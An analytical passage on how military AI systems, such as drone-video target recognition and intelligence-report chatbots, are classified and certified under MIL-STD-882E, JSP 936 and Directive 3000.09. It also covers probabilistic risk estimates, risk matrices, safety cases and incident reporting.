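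Engineers therefore replace probability with the degree of control that the software has:

1. **Autonomous:** the software controls dangerous equipment, and nobody can reliably detect a fault and intervene in time.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls dangerous equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards to work, or it displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent an accident.
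3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** a person or another system has to complete the software's command, or the software informs a critical decision. In both cases there are several independent safeguards.
4. **Influential:** the software informs an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident.
5. **No safety impact:** the software neither controls dangerous equipment nor provides information that affects safety.

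The category and the severity together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the level of rigour. At index 1, engineers have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety analysis or testing.

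If a programme skips the work for index 1, it has to record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. This is sensible because it treats missing evidence as a reason for concern. NASA's managers, by contrast, treated a lack of evidence about the shuttle as compatible with a one-in-100,000 risk.

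But the level of rigour only describes how much work engineers have done. Nobody has established that completing the work for index 1 even halves the chance of a failure.

### Classifying a target-recognition function

Suppose a model marks military vehicles and buildings in drone video. A wrong mark could get someone killed, so the severity is catastrophic however the armed force uses the model.

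In its first role, the model is a decision aid. Its marks appear on a screen, and an officer decides what to attack. The "influential" category applies to "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible harm. A decision to kill is more serious, so the model belongs at least in category 3. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards, such as a second sensor, a current map of schools and hospitals, and a reviewer who has not seen the model's answer. If the officer has only the model's mark and 20 seconds to think, category 2 fits better.

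In its second role, the model can also fire a weapon. It falls into category 2 if independent safeguards have time to stop it, and category 1 if they do not.

| Role of the model | Category | Index | Recorded risk if the required work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises an officer who has several independent safeguards | 3 | 2 | Serious |
| Advises an officer who has little else to go on | 2 | 1 | High |
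| Fires, but safeguards have time to stop it | 2 | 1 | High |
| Fires, and nobody can stop it in time | 1 | 1 | High |

These classifications involve judgement, and a developer could argue for a lower category to reduce its work. Still, the method correctly gives little credit for a person's approval of each strike alone. At Minab, a reviewer who had only the outdated database entry would not have counted as an independent safeguard against its error.

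The same model can therefore need different amounts of work depending on who uses it and how. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar from the Pentagon information centre DSIAC, describes a wider shift from considering equipment and operational risks separately to considering them as a combined risk. This shift requires changes to hazard analysis.

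The index is less useful at the top of the scale, where a poorly checked decision aid gets the same index as a weapon that nobody can stop. Moving from index 2 to index 1 adds only an analysis of the code, which reveals little about a neural network. The code that runs an image model may be short and correct, while the model's mistakes come from millions of numbers that it learned from examples. A developer could complete every listed task and still not know how the model would respond to a new kind of camouflage netting. The standard contains no guidance on AI or machine learning, according to slides from a 2023 conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association. Programmes can add their own tasks, such as checking where the training images came from.

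Engineers who still want a fault tree often assume that the software always fails, according to another NDIA presentation. The calculated risk then depends entirely on the other safeguards. Even this worst-case assumption may understate the risk if people find the software's real mistakes unusually hard to spot. Suppose an officer missed 2 per cent of the errors in a training exercise. If the software is assumed always to fail, the calculated risk is 2 per cent. Suppose also that in the field the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but its errors are so plausible that the officer misses 40 per cent of them. The true risk is then 4 per cent, twice the calculated figure.

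### British and American rules for AI

The UK Ministry of Defence has a directive specifically about AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936). It applies to decision-support tools as well as to robots and autonomous systems. The latest public version is from November 2024, and the ministry is supposed to review the directive at least every two years.

JSP 936 deliberately provides no scale of dependability. The officials who own a risk must judge whether they have enough evidence to rely on the system as much as they plan to. They must also understand any major uncertainty and tell everyone involved in the operation about it. This approach suits systems whose risks nobody can calculate, but two officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results without either breaking a rule.

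Some of its specific requirements are more useful. Any document or image that AI helped to produce must be labeled as such, and when AI gives an operator advice, the project should identify other sources of information. Either measure might have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship earlier. The directive may leave a loophole, because it excludes common office tools when the risk from their output is low. An analyst might consider a report-formatting chatbot an office tool, even if commanders will act on the reports.

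The ministry admits that the directive is partly "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools are still in development. UK Defence Journal reports that every major part of the ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. But the accompanying toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not public, according to Dstl's *Supporting Resources*, so outsiders cannot check how officials apply it. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of meeting the directive's requirements.

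The American rules for autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version still appears to be current. The directive is meant to prevent unintended attacks by reducing failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, according to GovCon Wire's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive; Kathleen Hicks Quoted*.

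The directive does not set a maximum failure rate either. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and developers must test weapons under realistic conditions. If learning changes how a weapon operates, it must be tested again. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defense secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

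The American directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. This exemption probably covers much of what Patriot does in automatic mode, despite its history of friendly fire, though the testing requirements still apply. The directive largely doesn't cover software like Maven when it only recommends targets, even if staff approve its recommendations too quickly to check them. JSP 936 covers such software better, but the American directive has a clearer procedure for stopping an autonomous weapon before anyone uses it.

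### Faster adoption and fewer testers

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which uses the Pentagon's new name. It tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, where what an AI system does doesn't fully match what people want. The strategy seeks to remove obstacles to adoption, including delays from testing and certification, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It also aims to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release.

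That leaves little time to gather evidence. At 100 outputs a day, testers could just about support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, provided they found no errors. They would have to start again with the next model, although evidence about the database and the human reviewers might still apply.

The Pentagon has also reduced its capacity for independent testing. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to check how weapons perform in realistic conditions and report the results. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to about 45 and ended its contractor support. He said that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still test weapons through their own agencies, but these agencies belong to the services that want the weapons, and the independent office now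 has fewer people to question their results.

The strategy and the cuts left MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09 unchanged, but they affect how much evidence an official will have when applying the two documents and how easily the Pentagon can grant exceptions to its own rules. An official could respond by restricting a new model to less dangerous tasks until testers catch up, which would preserve some of the speed Hegseth wants.

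### The case for more numbers

Some researchers think AI developers should do more of what nuclear engineers did. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, proposes a version of the reactor method for general-purpose AI. Analysts start with features of the system, such as its knowledge, abilities and access. They trace how each feature could lead to harm, then estimate the severity and likelihood of each path and record their reasons. For a chatbot that writes intelligence reports, one path would start with the chatbot inventing a ship's cargo and end with an armed team boarding the ship.

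This is a good way to find missing safeguards, and it can expose a disagreement about one step that an overall rating would hide. But the probability of any step that no one has measured is still an opinion.

Researchers can at least collect opinions systematically. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked experts to translate a model's results on a set of hacking problems into the probability that it would help a cyberattacker succeed. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to check such experts by also asking them questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and giving more weight to those who do well.

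Suppose an officer gives ranges for 20 quantities whose true values are known to the analyst, and claims to be 90 per cent sure of each range. If the officer is well calibrated, about two of the true values should fall outside the ranges. The chance of eight or more misses is about one in 2,400, so an analyst who saw that result should place little weight on the officer's other estimates. A good score is still imperfect evidence, since an expert who understands existing drones may know much less about how an enemy will deceive the next one.

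Expert estimates matter less once an armed force starts checking how the system performs in use. In a simple Bayesian model, the updated error rate is

(*a* + errors found) / (*b* + outputs checked),

where *a*/*b* is the experts' estimate and *b* is the number of checked outputs that their opinion is worth. Suppose they expect one error in 1,000 and their opinion is worth 2,000 outputs, so *a* is 2. Staff then check 3,000 random outputs and find 12 errors. The updated rate is 14/5,000, or 0.28 per cent. If they check 12,000 more and find 48 errors, it becomes 62/17,000, or 0.36 per cent, close to the observed 0.4 per cent. The experts were wrong by a factor of four, but their mistake no longer matters much. This works only while the conditions stay similar.

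### What a number can conceal

Critics worry that estimates like these look more precise than they are. Suppose that a wrongful strike requires five things to go wrong, and that analysts know each probability only to within a factor of three in either direction. Multiplying the five central estimates gives one in 10,000, and a commander might see only that figure. If the analysts' errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 3^√5, or 12, so the true risk could easily be one in 860 or one in 120,000. If every estimate is too low by a factor of three, perhaps because the analysts relied on the same manufacturer for all five, the true risk is one in 41.

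Analysts can reply by publishing the range and showing which step contributes most to it. That helps only if commanders read more than the middle figure, and the summary of the reactor safety study suggests that they may not even receive the range.

Using words instead does not avoid the problem. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. This can happen under MIL-STD-882E. A hazard that would cost $10 million and has a probability of two in a million is catastrophic and remote, so it is rated a serious risk. A hazard that would cost $9 million and has a probability of nine in 10,000 is critical and remote, so it is rated only a medium risk. The expected loss is $20 for the first and $8,100 for the second. A programme that spent its money on the serious risk first would be putting off a risk about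 400 times as large.

The matrix also treats one death and 150 deaths as equally catastrophic. Comparing expected harm directly is better where the data exist. Officials may still reasonably want a simple way to decide which hazards need senior attention, and a matrix with narrower bands would lead to fewer of these mistakes.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West raise a different objection, about who decides how much risk is acceptable. In their 2025 paper on weakened risk thresholds, they argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have replaced established engineering standards with vaguer tests of their own, and that claims of a US arms race then make it seem reasonable to approve systems that could not meet the established standards. They think this lets unverified systems into military use and makes the country less secure. They want AI to meet the thresholds that already apply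 to other defence systems, and democratic debate about how much harm is acceptable.

This is a strong argument against lowering a threshold just because a system cannot meet it, but not against using numbers, since the thresholds in question are often numerical. However, a strict threshold can also prevent an armed force from using a system that makes fewer mistakes than its current staff. A force that wants an exception on those grounds should have to present a comparison of the two on the same targets that accounts for the severity of the mistakes. For most military AI, nobody has published such a comparison.

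Refusing to give a number can hide a decision to accept a risk. Suppose a commander expects a targeting tool to save ten lives over 1,000 strikes, and an average wrongful strike kills 20 people. If the commander values all those lives equally, the tool is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one wrongful strike in 2,000. A commander who approves it without knowing the error rate is still betting that the rate is lower than that, or giving less weight to the people its mistakes would kill. Calculating the break-even rate does not require a forecast of the actual error rate, and it gives others something specific to question.

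### Safety cases and incident reports

One way to act on partial evidence is to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes this approach for the Pentagon, with evidence ranging from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity tests. Developers would first prepare for assurance, then establish it, and then maintain it while the system is in use.

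A safety case for the target-recognition model might claim that officers can use it as an aid in one region for the next month. That would depend on at least four smaller claims:

- the test images resemble recent images from the region, which engineers can check with a random sample;
- the model's error rate on those images is below 1 per cent;
- reviewers catch most of its mistakes, which an exercise with planted errors can measure;
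- the list of schools and hospitals is current and does not come from the targeting database.

The list contains numbers for whatever can be measured and other evidence for the rest. It also shows what would invalidate the approval. For example, if the enemy starts using new decoys, the first claim fails, and the low error rate no longer supports the approval. An official could then withdraw the model or allow it only for targets far from civilians.

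A safety case can also become paperwork if the people preparing it are collecting evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case should have identified the danger, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years.

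Independent reviewers can reduce this danger, but they need enough expertise and access. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions of safety cases as a basis for certifying AI. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but it is hard to write objective criteria that would ensure this. Suppliers may also want to keep how their models work secret, which conflicts with showing why the models are safe. A buyer could require access for auditors in the contract, although a supplier with few competitors might refuse.

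Incident reports help keep a safety case up to date. MIL-STD-882E requires officials to reconsider a risk if accidents or user reports show that it is higher than they thought. This works only if people report mistakes that hurt nobody. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation usually avoid a penalty. An armed force could offer similar protection to analysts who report nearly acting on a false AI output.

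The number of reports can be misleading. If analysts report a tenth of 200 errors in one year and half of 120 errors in the next, reports triple from 20 to 60 while errors fall by 40 per cent. An armed force could estimate the reporting rate by planting harmless errors and removing the unreported ones before they can affect an operation. If it plants 50, analysts report ten of them, and they report real errors at the same rate, then 20 reports of real errors mean about 100 occurred, with a range of roughly 60 to 200 because the reporting rate is uncertain. That range is wide, but if the safety case had set a limit of 50 errors a year, even the low estimate would give officials good reason to stop using the system.
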